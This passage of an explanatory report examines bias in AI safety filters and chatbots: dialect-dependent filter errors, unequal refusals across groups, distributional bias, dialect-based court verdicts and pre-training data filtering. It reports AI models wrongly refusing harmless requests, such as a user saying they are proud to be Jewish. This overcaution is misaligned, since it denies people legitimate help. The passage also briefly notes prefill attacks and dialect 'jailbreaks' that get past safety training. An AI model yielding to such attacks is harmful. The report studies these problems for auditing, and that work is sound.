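The best recent evidence on dialect comes from image generators, which often check a user's written prompt before generating an image. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) took 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in standard American English, used GPT-5.4 to rewrite each one in five other dialects, and ran three filters on all the prompts. The table shows two filters' false positive rates and the third filter's recall, calculated from the published differences.

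| Dialect of the prompt | Harmless prompts flagged by NSFW-T | Harmless prompts flagged by LatentGuard | Harmful prompts caught by OpenAI's moderation service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 3.8% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 8.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 2.8% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 8.6% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 1.3% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 6.5% | 25.4% |

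NSFW-T, a small open-source classifier, flagged harmless prompts in Chicano English nearly three times as often as their standard English versions, but it flagged Jamaican English less often than standard English. OpenAI's service almost never flagged a harmless prompt in any dialect, but it caught fewer harmful ones in African American English and Jamaican English. Switching filters could therefore replace one kind of unequal treatment with another.

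Kim and colleagues also say LatentGuard over-flags harmful prompts in dialect, because its recall was 15 percentage points higher on AAE than on standard English. But catching more harmful prompts is not an error. The false positives in the table are better evidence of a penalty for dialect, and they rose for three dialects and fell for two.

To test whether unfamiliar text of any kind would cause errors, the researchers also added random typos to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, as measured by a separate language model. The typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a percentage point, so the filter was evidently reacting to features of the dialects rather than to unusual spelling in general.

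No native speakers wrote or checked the prompts, and GPT-5.4 may have exaggerated the dialects. The filters checked image requests rather than a chatbot's responses. The study is good evidence that a guard's errors can depend on dialect, but its percentages would not apply to a test of chatbot responses.

### Refusals by the generator

Users may get a refusal even when the output test works perfectly, because the generator has learned to refuse some requests. Auditors who test the complete chatbot cannot determine which component is at fault unless they also record the generator's drafts.

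*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) tested whether generators protect some groups more than others. The researchers wrote 800 templates for harmful requests, such as a request for an essay on why a group should not hold senior jobs, and filled them in with 41 groups. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused more often when the target was Jews or Muslims than when it was Taoists. Among nationalities, requests about Americans, Canadians and the French had some of the lowest refusal rates. Only GPT-4o's refusal rates by gender showed no significant difference.

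All these requests should have been refused, so the lower refusal rates mean weaker protection for those groups. Gemini's pattern of responses barely changed when its adjustable safety filter was switched from off to blocking text with a high probability of harm. The refusals apparently came mostly from the generator, and this filter setting added little protection where the generator failed to refuse.

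Models can also be unfair by refusing harmless requests more often when they mention some groups than others. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. The older Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a response might seem discriminatory.

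Groups that get many wrongful refusals are not always the ones that need more protection. Airavata, a small Indian model, complied harmfully with 9.0% of prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group in the study. Al Hasan and Biswas suspect that safety training has focused on the most publicly prominent kinds of prejudice. Across the 21 models, wrongly refusing harmless requests had almost no correlation with complying with harmful ones, so making a model refuse more often does not reliably protect people.

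The evidence on wrongful refusals is stronger than the evidence on harmful compliance. Two language models judged the responses, and the refusal rates they found for the 21 models had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.36 for harmful compliance. One judge found harmful compliance by Llama 3.1 8B in 0.11% of cases and the other in 1.12%, so differences of a tenth of a percentage point between groups mean little.

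In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared users who stated their identity with users who signalled it through dialect. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to complete Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts began with a short biography, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others had no biography and gave the instruction in African American English, Singapore English or standard English. A second model, Qwen3-VL 8B, never refused.

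Nearly 98% of Gemma's refusals were "soft", meaning that the response avoided the task, for example with a request for the full prompt. The table shows how many there were in about 2,200 responses for each version.

| Version of the prompt | Soft refusals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Biography of a Black man | 630 | 29% |
| Biography of a white or Singaporean man (average of the two) | 424 | 19% |
| AAE, no biography | 116 | 5% |
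| Standard English, no biography | 95 | 4% |
| Singapore English, no biography | 16 | 1% |

For AAE, the results don't support Haq and Saldías's conclusion that dialect acts as a "jailbreak" that bypasses the model's safety training. AAE had slightly more soft refusals than standard English without a biography. Most of the difference they attribute to dialect seems to come from removing the biography. Asking for the rest of an incomplete sentence may also reflect confusion rather than caution about race. The gap between the Black biography and the others is still troubling, because those prompts differed by only one word.

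These results do not necessarily conflict with the image study, in which dialect often led to more flags. Haq and Saldías measured whether a generator declined a task, while Kim and colleagues measured whether separate filters flagged a prompt. The same user could have prompts flagged by a filter and tasks declined by a generator.

### Repairing the classifier

One fix is to improve the labels. Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets, with five ratings for each. Without extra information, 42.5% of ratings of tweets in African American English (AAE) said the tweet could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions identified the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may just have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Three quarters of the workers were white, and AAE speakers would be better judges of whether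 a phrase is offensive, though they will sometimes disagree with each other too.

Better labels don't help much if nearly all the examples that mention a group are abusive. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used identity words harmlessly, just enough to bring the percentage of toxic examples among those containing each word down to the percentage in the whole dataset. They also balanced the passages by length because toxic comments tend to be short. They assumed that the articles were not toxic, and a check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5% were not.

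They tested the result on 77,000 artificial sentences, such as "I am a gay person, ask me anything", that named many identities. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on these sentences and stayed almost the same on ordinary comments (0.960 before and 0.959 after). Adding the same number of random passages did not help, so the gain came from choosing the right examples.

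Reweighting can balance the data without new examples. To bring the toxic share of comments containing "gay" down from about 58% to 9.6%, developers would have to count each harmless one about 13 times. This is simple, but the classifier would then depend heavily on a few hundred comments, including any mislabeled ones. New examples are usually better if developers can get them.

Kim and colleagues found that a few training examples of each dialect may be enough to nearly close the gap in false positive rates. When they trained a classifier only on standard English, its false positive rates on the dialects differed from its rate on standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When 1% of the training prompts (roughly 40) were in dialect, the gap fell to about 0.1 points. With 0.5% in dialect, it was 5.2 points, and drawing equally from every dialect in each training batch cut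 it to 3.0. Results varied so much between training runs that this last improvement may be due to chance. Both the training and test prompts came from GPT-5.4, so a classifier might need many more examples to handle prompts from real speakers.

Matched pairs can train the classifier to disregard a group's name when reaching a verdict. A developer might take an acceptable answer about a Muslim family planning a wedding, write the same answer about a Christian family, and label both acceptable. The training data also needs hateful statements about both groups, or the classifier may start to miss abuse, as Lenin and colleagues' guard did when trained without unsafe counterparts.

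Swapping names requires judgement, because some sentences are acceptable about one group and false or offensive about another. An answer about a Muslim family fasting during Ramadan makes no sense if the swap makes the family Christian.

### Auditing false positives by group

Developers should report errors separately for each group, before and after a repair. The table shows an invented audit of 4,000 responses that people judged acceptable. The auditors deliberately included many responses that mention a group or quote AAE.

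| Acceptable responses | Checked | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate | Difference from overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group mentioned | 2,000 | 40 | 2% | −3 points |
| Mention Christians | 500 | 15 | 3% | −2 points |
| Mention Muslims | 500 | 40 | 8% | +3 points |
| Mention gay people | 500 | 45 | 9% | +4 points |
| Quote AAE | 500 | 60 | 12% | +7 points |
| All | 4,000 | 200 | 5% | |

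Dixon and colleagues summarise such differences by adding up their sizes:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR_t|

FPR is the overall false positive rate and FPR_t is the rate for group t. Here the total is 19 percentage points. The total helps compare two versions of a classifier on the same audit, but it doesn't show which group is affected, so developers should also publish each group's rate.

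An ordinary sample of traffic could easily hide these differences. If 96% of live responses mentioned no group and each of the other four kinds made up 1%, the overall false positive rate would be about 2.2%, even though the test blocked one in eight acceptable responses that quoted AAE.

The audit's sample is also too small to show that the test treats gay people worse than Muslims. With 500 responses, a measured rate of 8% has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. The gap between Muslims and Christians is unlikely to be due to chance, but it might reflect different subjects, since the responses about Muslims may have discussed terrorism more often. To check, the auditors could change "Muslim" to "Christian" in the 40 flagged responses wherever the sentence still made sense. If 30 of them then passed, the word itself would be the main cause of the flags.

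Al Hasan and Biswas deal with a related problem, in which one group appears in toxic prompts more often than another. They calculate each group's refusal rate separately for harmless and toxic prompts, then combine the two rates in the same proportions for every group. This changed some models' estimates by one or two percentage points.

The rates in the table depend on the threshold. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposed measures that avoid this by comparing the whole range of scores for each group. These measures have to compare scores between groups as well as within them. In an imaginary example from Dixon and colleagues, a classifier has an AUC of 0.93 for each of three groups but only 0.79 when it ranks them together, because it gives one group higher scores throughout. Any single threshold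 would then treat that group more harshly.

Developers need the same table for false negatives. Auditors who tested only harmless sentences would have found Wang and Song's models fairly even across groups and missed the hateful statements about women that the models failed to flag.

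## Bias that shows only across many responses

Even if an output test made no mistakes about any group, the responses it passed could together give a biased picture of the world. For example, Thoppilan and colleagues thought LaMDA might show too few women as chief executives. LaMDA chooses its words partly at random, so this kind of bias lies in how likely it is to give each response.

*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) distinguishes an instance harm, which one output causes by itself, from a distributional harm, which appears only in aggregate. A slur is an instance harm. The sentence "he was a doctor" harms nobody, but a model that makes most doctors male when the context leaves their gender open may cause a distributional harm. Developers can try to reduce the number of slurs, but to address the bias about doctors they have to compare how often doctors of each gender appear.

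*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) describes subtle patterns, such as a model using passive verbs more often with female names than with male ones, or a story generator never making its villains women. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes a similar problem in Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained to follow written rules. If Sparrow obeys its rule on stereotypes, it will not write that "women don't make good scientists", but it may still rarely mention women when a user asks about notable scientists. The paper also found that reinforcement learning on several objectives at once can amplify bias.

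### Why the test leaves the proportions alone

Let P(y) be the probability that the generator writes response y, and a(y) the chance that the test accepts it. If the system delivers the first draft that passes, the probability D(y) that a user receives y is proportional to P(y) × a(y), as in the earlier formula for filtered text. For any two responses, m and f, this gives:

D(m) / D(f) = [P(m) / P(f)] × [a(m) / a(f)]

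If the test finds m and f equally acceptable, the last fraction is 1 and they keep their original ratio.

Suppose a generator writes stories about a chief executive, who is a man in 88% of them and a woman in 12%. A test that accepts 95% of each kind passes, on average, 83.6 stories about men and 11.4 about women from every 100 drafts, which is still a ratio of 88 to 12. A stricter threshold doesn't change the ratio as long as it rejects the same share of each kind.

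Removing openly sexist stories barely reduces the imbalance either. If 8 of the 88 stories about men contain a sexist remark and the test catches all of them, men still feature in 80 of the remaining 92 stories, or 87%, down from 88%.

The proportions can change if the system also ranks the drafts that pass, as LaMDA does. With four drafts per request, a ranking that always put stories about women first would deliver one for 40% of requests. If it always put stories about men first, it would deliver a story about a woman only about once in 4,800 requests. No developer would set up such a ranking on purpose, but a score for quality or probability could slightly favour one kind of story. Before fine-tuning, LaMDA selected responses partly by probability, which might well favour the more common version.

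### Rejecting acceptable stories to reach a target

A filter can correct the imbalance by treating the two kinds of story differently. To deliver an even split, it would accept every story about a woman and a random 12/88, or 13.6%, of the stories about men. It would then accept 24% of all drafts, so each delivered story would take about 4.2 drafts on average.

More generally, if a share s of drafts feature women and the developer wants a larger share t, the average cost is:

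drafts per delivered response = t / s

The table applies this to the same generator. The last column assumes that the system gives up after four drafts.

| Target share of women | Stories about men accepted | Drafts per delivered story | Requests with no accepted draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (no correction) | 100% | 1.0 | 0% |
| 25% | 41% | 2.1 | 7% |
| 40% | 20% | 3.3 | 24% |
| 50% | 14% | 4.2 | 33% |

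Every draft that this filter rejects is acceptable by itself, so the developer pays for good stories that nobody reads. Choosing the character's gender at random and putting it in the generator's instructions would be cheaper, because it takes only one draft.

Both methods need a target, which no classifier can supply. An even split between men and women may be reasonable for invented characters. It would be wrong for a question about who runs the largest companies today, since most of the correct answers are men, or for a user who wants a story about her father.

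The filter also has to recognise the attribute it is balancing. If it misclassifies 10% of the stories about men as stories about women, it will accept all of those, and women's share of the delivered stories will be 38% instead of 50%. Misclassifying 10% of the stories about women as stories about men lowers women's share only to about 48%, because there are far fewer stories about women to misclassify.

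### Two proposals for controlling proportions

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, treated the problem as one of finding a new distribution that meets the target and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original model. For a rule that every response must satisfy, the answer is an ordinary filter that gives each text a weight of 0 or 1. For a target share, each text instead gets a weight that depends on whether it has the attribute:

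p(x) ∝ P(x) × e^(λφ(x))

Here φ(x) is 1 if the text features a woman and 0 if not, and λ is a number that the method adjusts until the average reaches the target. For the chief executives, λ is about 1.99, which multiplies the probability of each story about a woman, relative to a story about a man, by 7.3. The filter in the previous example has the same effect because only the ratio of the weights matters.

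Khalifa and colleagues then retrained the generator to imitate the new distribution, so it could write balanced text without discarding drafts. They tried this on GPT-2 with a target of 50% women in its biographies, and women's share rose from 7.4% to about 36%. Rejecting drafts from the original model would have reached 50%, but it would have taken about 6.8 drafts per biography.

Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, worked on rejection at the time of writing. Their sampler accepts a draft x with probability:

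min(1, p(x) / (β q(x)))

In this formula, p is the target distribution, q is the distribution the drafts come from, and β sets the balance between accuracy and the number of drafts needed. In the chief executive example, β = 4.17 gives an exactly even split with 4.2 drafts per story. Lowering β to 2 reduces this to 2.7 drafts per story, but only 32% of the chief executives are women. The sampler also estimates how far its output is from the target, so the developer can decide when the result is close enough.

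Eikema and colleagues also tested the sampler on biographies, requiring that all be about scientists and half be about women. They could get as close to the target as they wanted by discarding more drafts. They needed to discard fewer when the starting generator was better, so a developer could combine the two proposals by retraining the model first and then discarding drafts to correct the remaining imbalance.

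These experiments used GPT-2 and a narrow kind of text. A general-purpose chatbot would need separate targets for many subjects and a way to recognise each request's subject. Its starting proportions would also change whenever the developer updated the model, so the system would have to keep counting the attribute in logged responses and adjust its acceptance rates accordingly.

### Verdicts that depend on dialect

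Distributional bias matters more when a model helps make decisions about people. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 versions of five language models short texts in African American English (AAE) or standard American English and asked about their writers. Some texts came in pairs with the same meaning, such as two beginning "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". The prompts never mentioned race.

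In one experiment, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant of an unspecified crime, and the only evidence was a text by the defendant. They convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English (AAE) and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In another, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of AAE cases and 22.8% of standard English cases. The models also matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs.

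An output test would find almost no evidence of bias here, because each response is a one-word verdict and the models also convicted most speakers of standard English. Out of 1,000 defendants who speak African American English, the models would convict about 687, which is about 66 more than at the rate for standard English, but nothing in an individual verdict would show whether it was one of the extra convictions.

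The experiment also suggests why a model can pass ordinary bias tests and still make biased decisions. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. They rated the adjectives that each model associated with African Americans on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named the group, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When the prompt used the dialect without naming the group, the average was about −1.1 for both models. Larger models also showed less open prejudice than smaller ones but more prejudice against the dialect.

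Hofmann and colleagues also tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and text with added errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing doesn't explain the results. The courtroom task is artificial, though, since no sensible system would convict someone because of a tweet, and a modern chatbot might refuse to try. Most of the models were small and old even in 2024, but the gap in convictions appeared in every model that could do the task, including GPT-4.

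### Choosing between two people

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from 2024 or earlier on 21 stereotypes. GPT-4 looked almost unbiased on existing benchmarks. It correctly declined to choose 98% of the time when a question gave too little information to tell which of two people had done something wrong.

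The researchers then adapted two methods from psychology. In the first, the model had to write one of two group names beside each word in a list. In one list, GPT-4 put "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that simple models of word meaning, built only from data on which words occur together, also reproduce the results of human tests of this kind.

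This first test probably overstates racial bias, since "black" has gloomy meanings in English unrelated to race. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average score in Bai and colleagues' larger replication was 0.71 for this list but about zero when the test used typical Black, Hispanic or Asian names.

The second method is closer to real use. The model wrote profiles of two people and then assigned each a role. In one example, a married couple, Julia and Ben, were to lead workshops on weddings and management. GPT-4 was more likely to assign weddings to Julia and management to Ben, although it overwhelmingly rejects the claim that women are bad at managing people. It was also more likely to recommend applicants with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for lower-status jobs. Across the eight models, decisions were less biased than word associations, but 19 of the 21 stereotypes still affected the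 decisions.

The bias seems to show more when a model compares people. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 about one person at a time, it approved of women studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time, a much smaller gap than when it had to divide the subjects between a man and a woman. A developer whose product ranks job applicants should audit the rankings, because tests of one applicant at a time may miss the bias.

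Bai and colleagues also ran a moderation tool on GPT-4's responses. The tool flagged none of the decisions for 20 of the 21 stereotypes, and 3.1% of the decisions for sexual orientation. It was working as designed, because it scored text for hate, harassment, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and had no category for unequal treatment. Many output tests have similar categories.

A guard model with a written policy on gender roles might flag the answer about Julia and Ben, since both people appear in one response. But if it blocked every answer that gave Julia the wedding workshop, she would always get the management workshop, which would be just as unfair to Ben. With no other information about the couple, each of them should get each workshop about half the time, and a rule about single answers cannot require that.

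### Bias in tasks that have nothing to do with the person

Bias is hard to measure in a model that refuses many of the test questions, because the few answers that remain are a poor basis for comparing groups. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026) examines four benchmarks that show a model a photograph and ask, for example, whether the person is a chief executive or a secretary. GPT-5 refused between 49% and 97% of the prompts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused between 81% and 100%.

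To get around this, the researchers attached an image of a face with a note such as "I've attached my photo" and then asked for something unrelated, such as a story about an imaginary person. None of the models they checked refused. They then tested 20 models and compared the stories written for users of different genders and races. They ignored the characters' own gender and race because matching those to the user might be harmless personalisation.

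Each model's score measured how far its output departed from an equal split between groups, from 0 for no difference to 100 for the maximum. For example, if 60% of the engineers appeared in stories for men and 40% in stories for women, the score for engineers would be 10.

| Model | Stories, by gender | Stories, by race | Exam questions, by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 0.5 |
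| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.6 | 17.7 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.6 | 23.7 | 1.4 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 48.0 | 26.5 | 1.4 |

The exam column shows small differences in accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Bias was much greater in stories, where the model has more freedom. Stories for men more often included mechanics, and stories for women more often included nurses. In a third task, explaining technical terms, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to give white users harder explanations of physics.

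Chance would give even an unbiased model a score above zero, because the measure counts differences in either direction. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for judging how serious the bias is. But chance would not explain why the most uneven jobs followed familiar stereotypes. A model's score on one task barely predicted its score on another, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.21, so a developer can't test a chatbot on stories and assume the result applies to explanations.

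Bias can also affect whether an answer is correct. For *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles*, Jahara, Dredze and Levy (2025) generated 6,048 puzzles in which a model uses clues to work out facts such as who is the doctor and who is the nurse. Each puzzle had three versions with the same logical structure. The answer fitted a gender stereotype in one version and contradicted it in another, while the third replaced the names with labels such as "Person A".

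The researchers counted how many swaps it would take to correct each model's answer. In the smallest puzzles, Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers in the gendered category needed an average of 0.21 swaps when the correct answer fitted the stereotype, 0.35 in the neutral version and 0.46 when the correct answer contradicted the stereotype. All the models did better when the correct answer fitted the stereotype than when it contradicted it. Yet when Jahara and colleagues asked directly whether a man or a woman was more likely to be doing something, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini refused to answer most of the time.

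A test for inappropriate content would pass "Alice is the nurse" whether or not it was the right answer to the puzzle. Comparing the response with the puzzle's solution would catch a wrong answer, but decisions about jobs or loans rarely have a known correct answer.

Asking Llama 3.1 70B to reason step by step reduced the gap between the two gendered versions by an average of 56%. Telling it to be unbiased left the gap unchanged for the largest puzzles and widened it for the other three sizes. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* also reports that reasoning reduces bias, but only in some cases. Many newer models reason by default, so they may do better on these puzzles than the 2024 models that Jahara and colleagues tested.

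### Auditing with paired prompts

Developers can measure unequal treatment by sending the system pairs of prompts that differ only in the person's name, group or dialect. A clinic might write a message about chest pain, sign one copy "Emily" and the other "Lakisha", and record whether the chatbot advises going to hospital immediately. Either answer could pass an output test, since a doctor might reasonably give it, so the clinic would need to repeat this with many messages and compare how often each name gets the urgent advice. It should test the whole system, with the output test on, and count refusals as a separate outcome.

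The comparison also needs a baseline, which *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) lacks. Veldanda gave five models decisions in hiring, medical triage, credit and law, and asked them to explain each one to people with different names. The 400 pairs of explanations differed significantly on all eight measures, including length and tone. But Veldanda ignored the direction of each difference and tested only whether its typical size was above zero. Any two explanations are likely to differ in length by a few words, so pairs of explanations written for white men with different names would probably have differed significantly too.

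It is more informative to measure which group got longer explanations, and here the results were mixed. Explanations for women were on average 17.3 words longer than those for men. Explanations for Muslims were 14.2 words shorter than those for Christians and gave fewer separate reasons, but this comparison used only eight scenarios. The average difference between explanations for racial minorities and white people was 2.2 words, which was not significant. An auditor could improve this design by adding pairs of names from the same group and checking whether the differences between groups are larger than those within them.

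Small gaps take many responses to detect. To tell a rate p₁ from a rate p₂, the number needed in each group is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

| Rates to tell apart | Responses needed per group |
|---|---|
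| 60% and 50% | about 385 |
| 60% and 55% | about 1,530 |
| 60% and 58% | about 9,500 |
| 68.7% and 62.1% (Hofmann and colleagues' convictions) | about 810 |
| 27.7% and 22.8% (their death sentences) | about 1,230 |

Matching the prompts can reduce these numbers. Suppose the urgent advice goes only to Emily in 10% of pairs and only to Lakisha in 5%, and both get the same advice in the rest. The gap is still five percentage points, but an analysis that uses the pairing needs only about 470 pairs.

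The formula applies only when responses are independent. Sending one message about chest pain 1,530 times would give a precise answer about that message but very little information about others, so the clinic needs a wide range of messages. It also needs several names for each group, because a single name may suggest someone's age or class as well as their race. If it compares many groups, it should expect some false alarms. With ten independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

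This check would rarely work on live requests when answers vary at random. The system would change the patient's name, generate a second answer and block the first if the two disagree. Suppose the chatbot gives urgent advice to 60% of patients with one kind of name and 55% with the other. Two answers for different kinds of name will disagree 49% of the time, compared with 48% for two answers that both use the kind of name with the 60% rate. The check would block about half of all answers, and nearly all the disagreements would be due to chance.

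## Choosing between an output test and earlier remedies

Developers can also intervene before a generator responds, by changing its pre-training text or retraining it later. These remedies matter most where an output test is weakest, such as when the generator lacks knowledge or its bias shows only across many responses. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from small models, and some of the remedies introduce new biases.

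### Deleting text before pre-training

Welbl and colleagues tried data filtering on the same model they used to study output filtering. They used Perspective API to score the toxicity of the documents in C4, a large collection of web pages, and trained new models only on documents below a chosen score. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations of a toxic prompt was probably toxic.

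| Documents kept | No output filter | With an output filter |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| 85% | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 57% | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 22% | 0.41 | 0.08 |

The output filter alone worked better than the strictest data filter, which discarded 78% of the documents, and using both worked best. If every prompt carried the same risk, the data filter cut the risk per text from about 7.8% to 2.1%, and the output filter cut it to 1.5%. With both filters, the measured risk was about 0.3%, slightly below the roughly 0.4% expected if they worked independently.

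But the strictest data filter also made the model worse at predicting text. The model's loss rose to roughly that of a model a third of its size, and its accuracy on a test of predicting words from a long passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. A toxicity filter should raise loss on toxic documents, and this one raised it by 34% on the most toxic ones, but it also raised loss by 7% on the least toxic ones.

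Filtering raised loss most on text about marginalised groups. The original model had almost the same loss on text about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but the filtered models had higher loss on text about female actors. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering but the largest increase afterwards. Filtering also raised loss more on African American English, which already made up only 0.07% of C4's documents, than on white-aligned English.

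Keeling gives two reasons why deletion can backfire. A blocklist that removes every page with the word "twink", slang for a young gay man, may remove whole LGBTQ+ sites and leave the model with a weaker understanding of their subjects. A model that has read little abuse may also fail to recognise it, either in a user's message or in its own drafts. Welbl and colleagues' results modestly support the second point. A toxicity classifier that used the filtered model's internal state had an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for one that used the original model's.

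*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) supports the first point. The study tested four pre-training filters and three guard models on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a blocklist of sexual words flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% and 21.5%, respectively. A developer who uses both kinds of tool may therefore delete much of the text about transgender people from the training data and then block some of what the model writes about them.

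Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that a filter flagged and 91.3% of the text that a guard flagged. These percentages are rough because both annotators were linguistics students and their 500 sentences included extra cases where the systems disagreed. Some of the flags may also have been reasonable. The blocklist flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central Americans. That rate is so high that many of the sentences may have come from similar pages, perhaps adult sites.

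Mistakes in a data filter are also harder to undo than mistakes in an output test. A developer can correct the test in a day, but restoring deleted text means pre-training the model again or training it further.

### Rewriting, balancing and adding text

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues tested alternatives to deleting unsafe text from training data, using models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for safety and had a language model rewrite the riskier passages with more context. They turned the worst material into examples of refusals and lessons about ethics. They then gave every model ordinary safety training and fine-tuned it on mathematics problems to see whether the safety training would last.

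| Pre-training text | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and ethics lessons added | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never exposed to unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. But rewriting that text for training can introduce a biased perspective. In one example, a page about postcards of a 1920 lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent blames "racism and a lack of understanding". Someone has to decide whether that description is fair, and the researchers produced about 100 billion tokens of such rewritten text.

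In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) show why deletion is especially awkward in medicine. They invented a world in which drugs cause good or bad outcomes, and trained models with 135 million parameters on descriptions of it. A model was allowed to explain that drug B causes heart failure, but was supposed to refuse requests to name a drug that would cause heart failure in someone. Deleting only the text that answered such requests did not work well. The model could still reason backwards from the side effects, and it gave harmful answers to 30.6% of requests when attackers supplied the first word of the response.

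Deleting every mention of a bad outcome nearly eliminated these answers but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.46% to 53.89%. Patients need to know about side effects, so this remedy would be unacceptable in a medical chatbot.

These two experiments measured compliance with harmful requests. Deletion worked better against stereotypes in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026), which used small models trained on about 100 million words. Removing toxic and hateful sentences, 3.39% of the corpus, made the models less likely to prefer a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, and slightly reduced their language skills. Removing the same number of harmless sentences reduced their skills by a similar amount but reduced the bias less. Rewriting the toxic sentences helped surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriting model added its own biases.

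Balancing the corpus also reduced bias. Trhlik and colleagues added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word, which made the corpus about 59% larger. Randomly changing references to race and gender worked better and slightly improved the models' language skills. However, *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) cites an earlier finding that swapping often hides a model's bias and has little effect after fine-tuning for a particular task.

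Results from larger models are less encouraging. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 pre-training recipes for models with a billion parameters. Removing Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral but moved race scores in opposite directions on two benchmarks. Keeping only the top 10% of documents by quality raised an overall bias score by 3.7 percentage points with one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 with another. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by more than 19 points among ten smaller models that differed only in their random seed.

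In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to the training data instead of filtering it out. They kept the amount of clean text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The table shows the toxicity of the resulting one-billion-parameter models' responses on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Treatment after pre-training | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
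|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering of the internal state | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The abusive posts made the untreated model worse but easier to correct. The proposed explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. For a concept i with direction vᵢ (a vector of length 1), the overlap is:

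entanglement(i) = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

If this value is close to 1, suppressing one concept also disturbs another. In a tiny model, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. The same effect might partly explain semantic haze, since a custom that rarely appears in the corpus may share a direction with other customs.

Developers still have reasons to limit how much abuse they add. With steering, the benefit shrank once 4chan text made up more than 10% of the corpus. The experiment also measured toxicity but not politely worded stereotypes. The extra abuse would be a liability if someone used the model without the later treatment.

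### Training the generator on the test's verdicts

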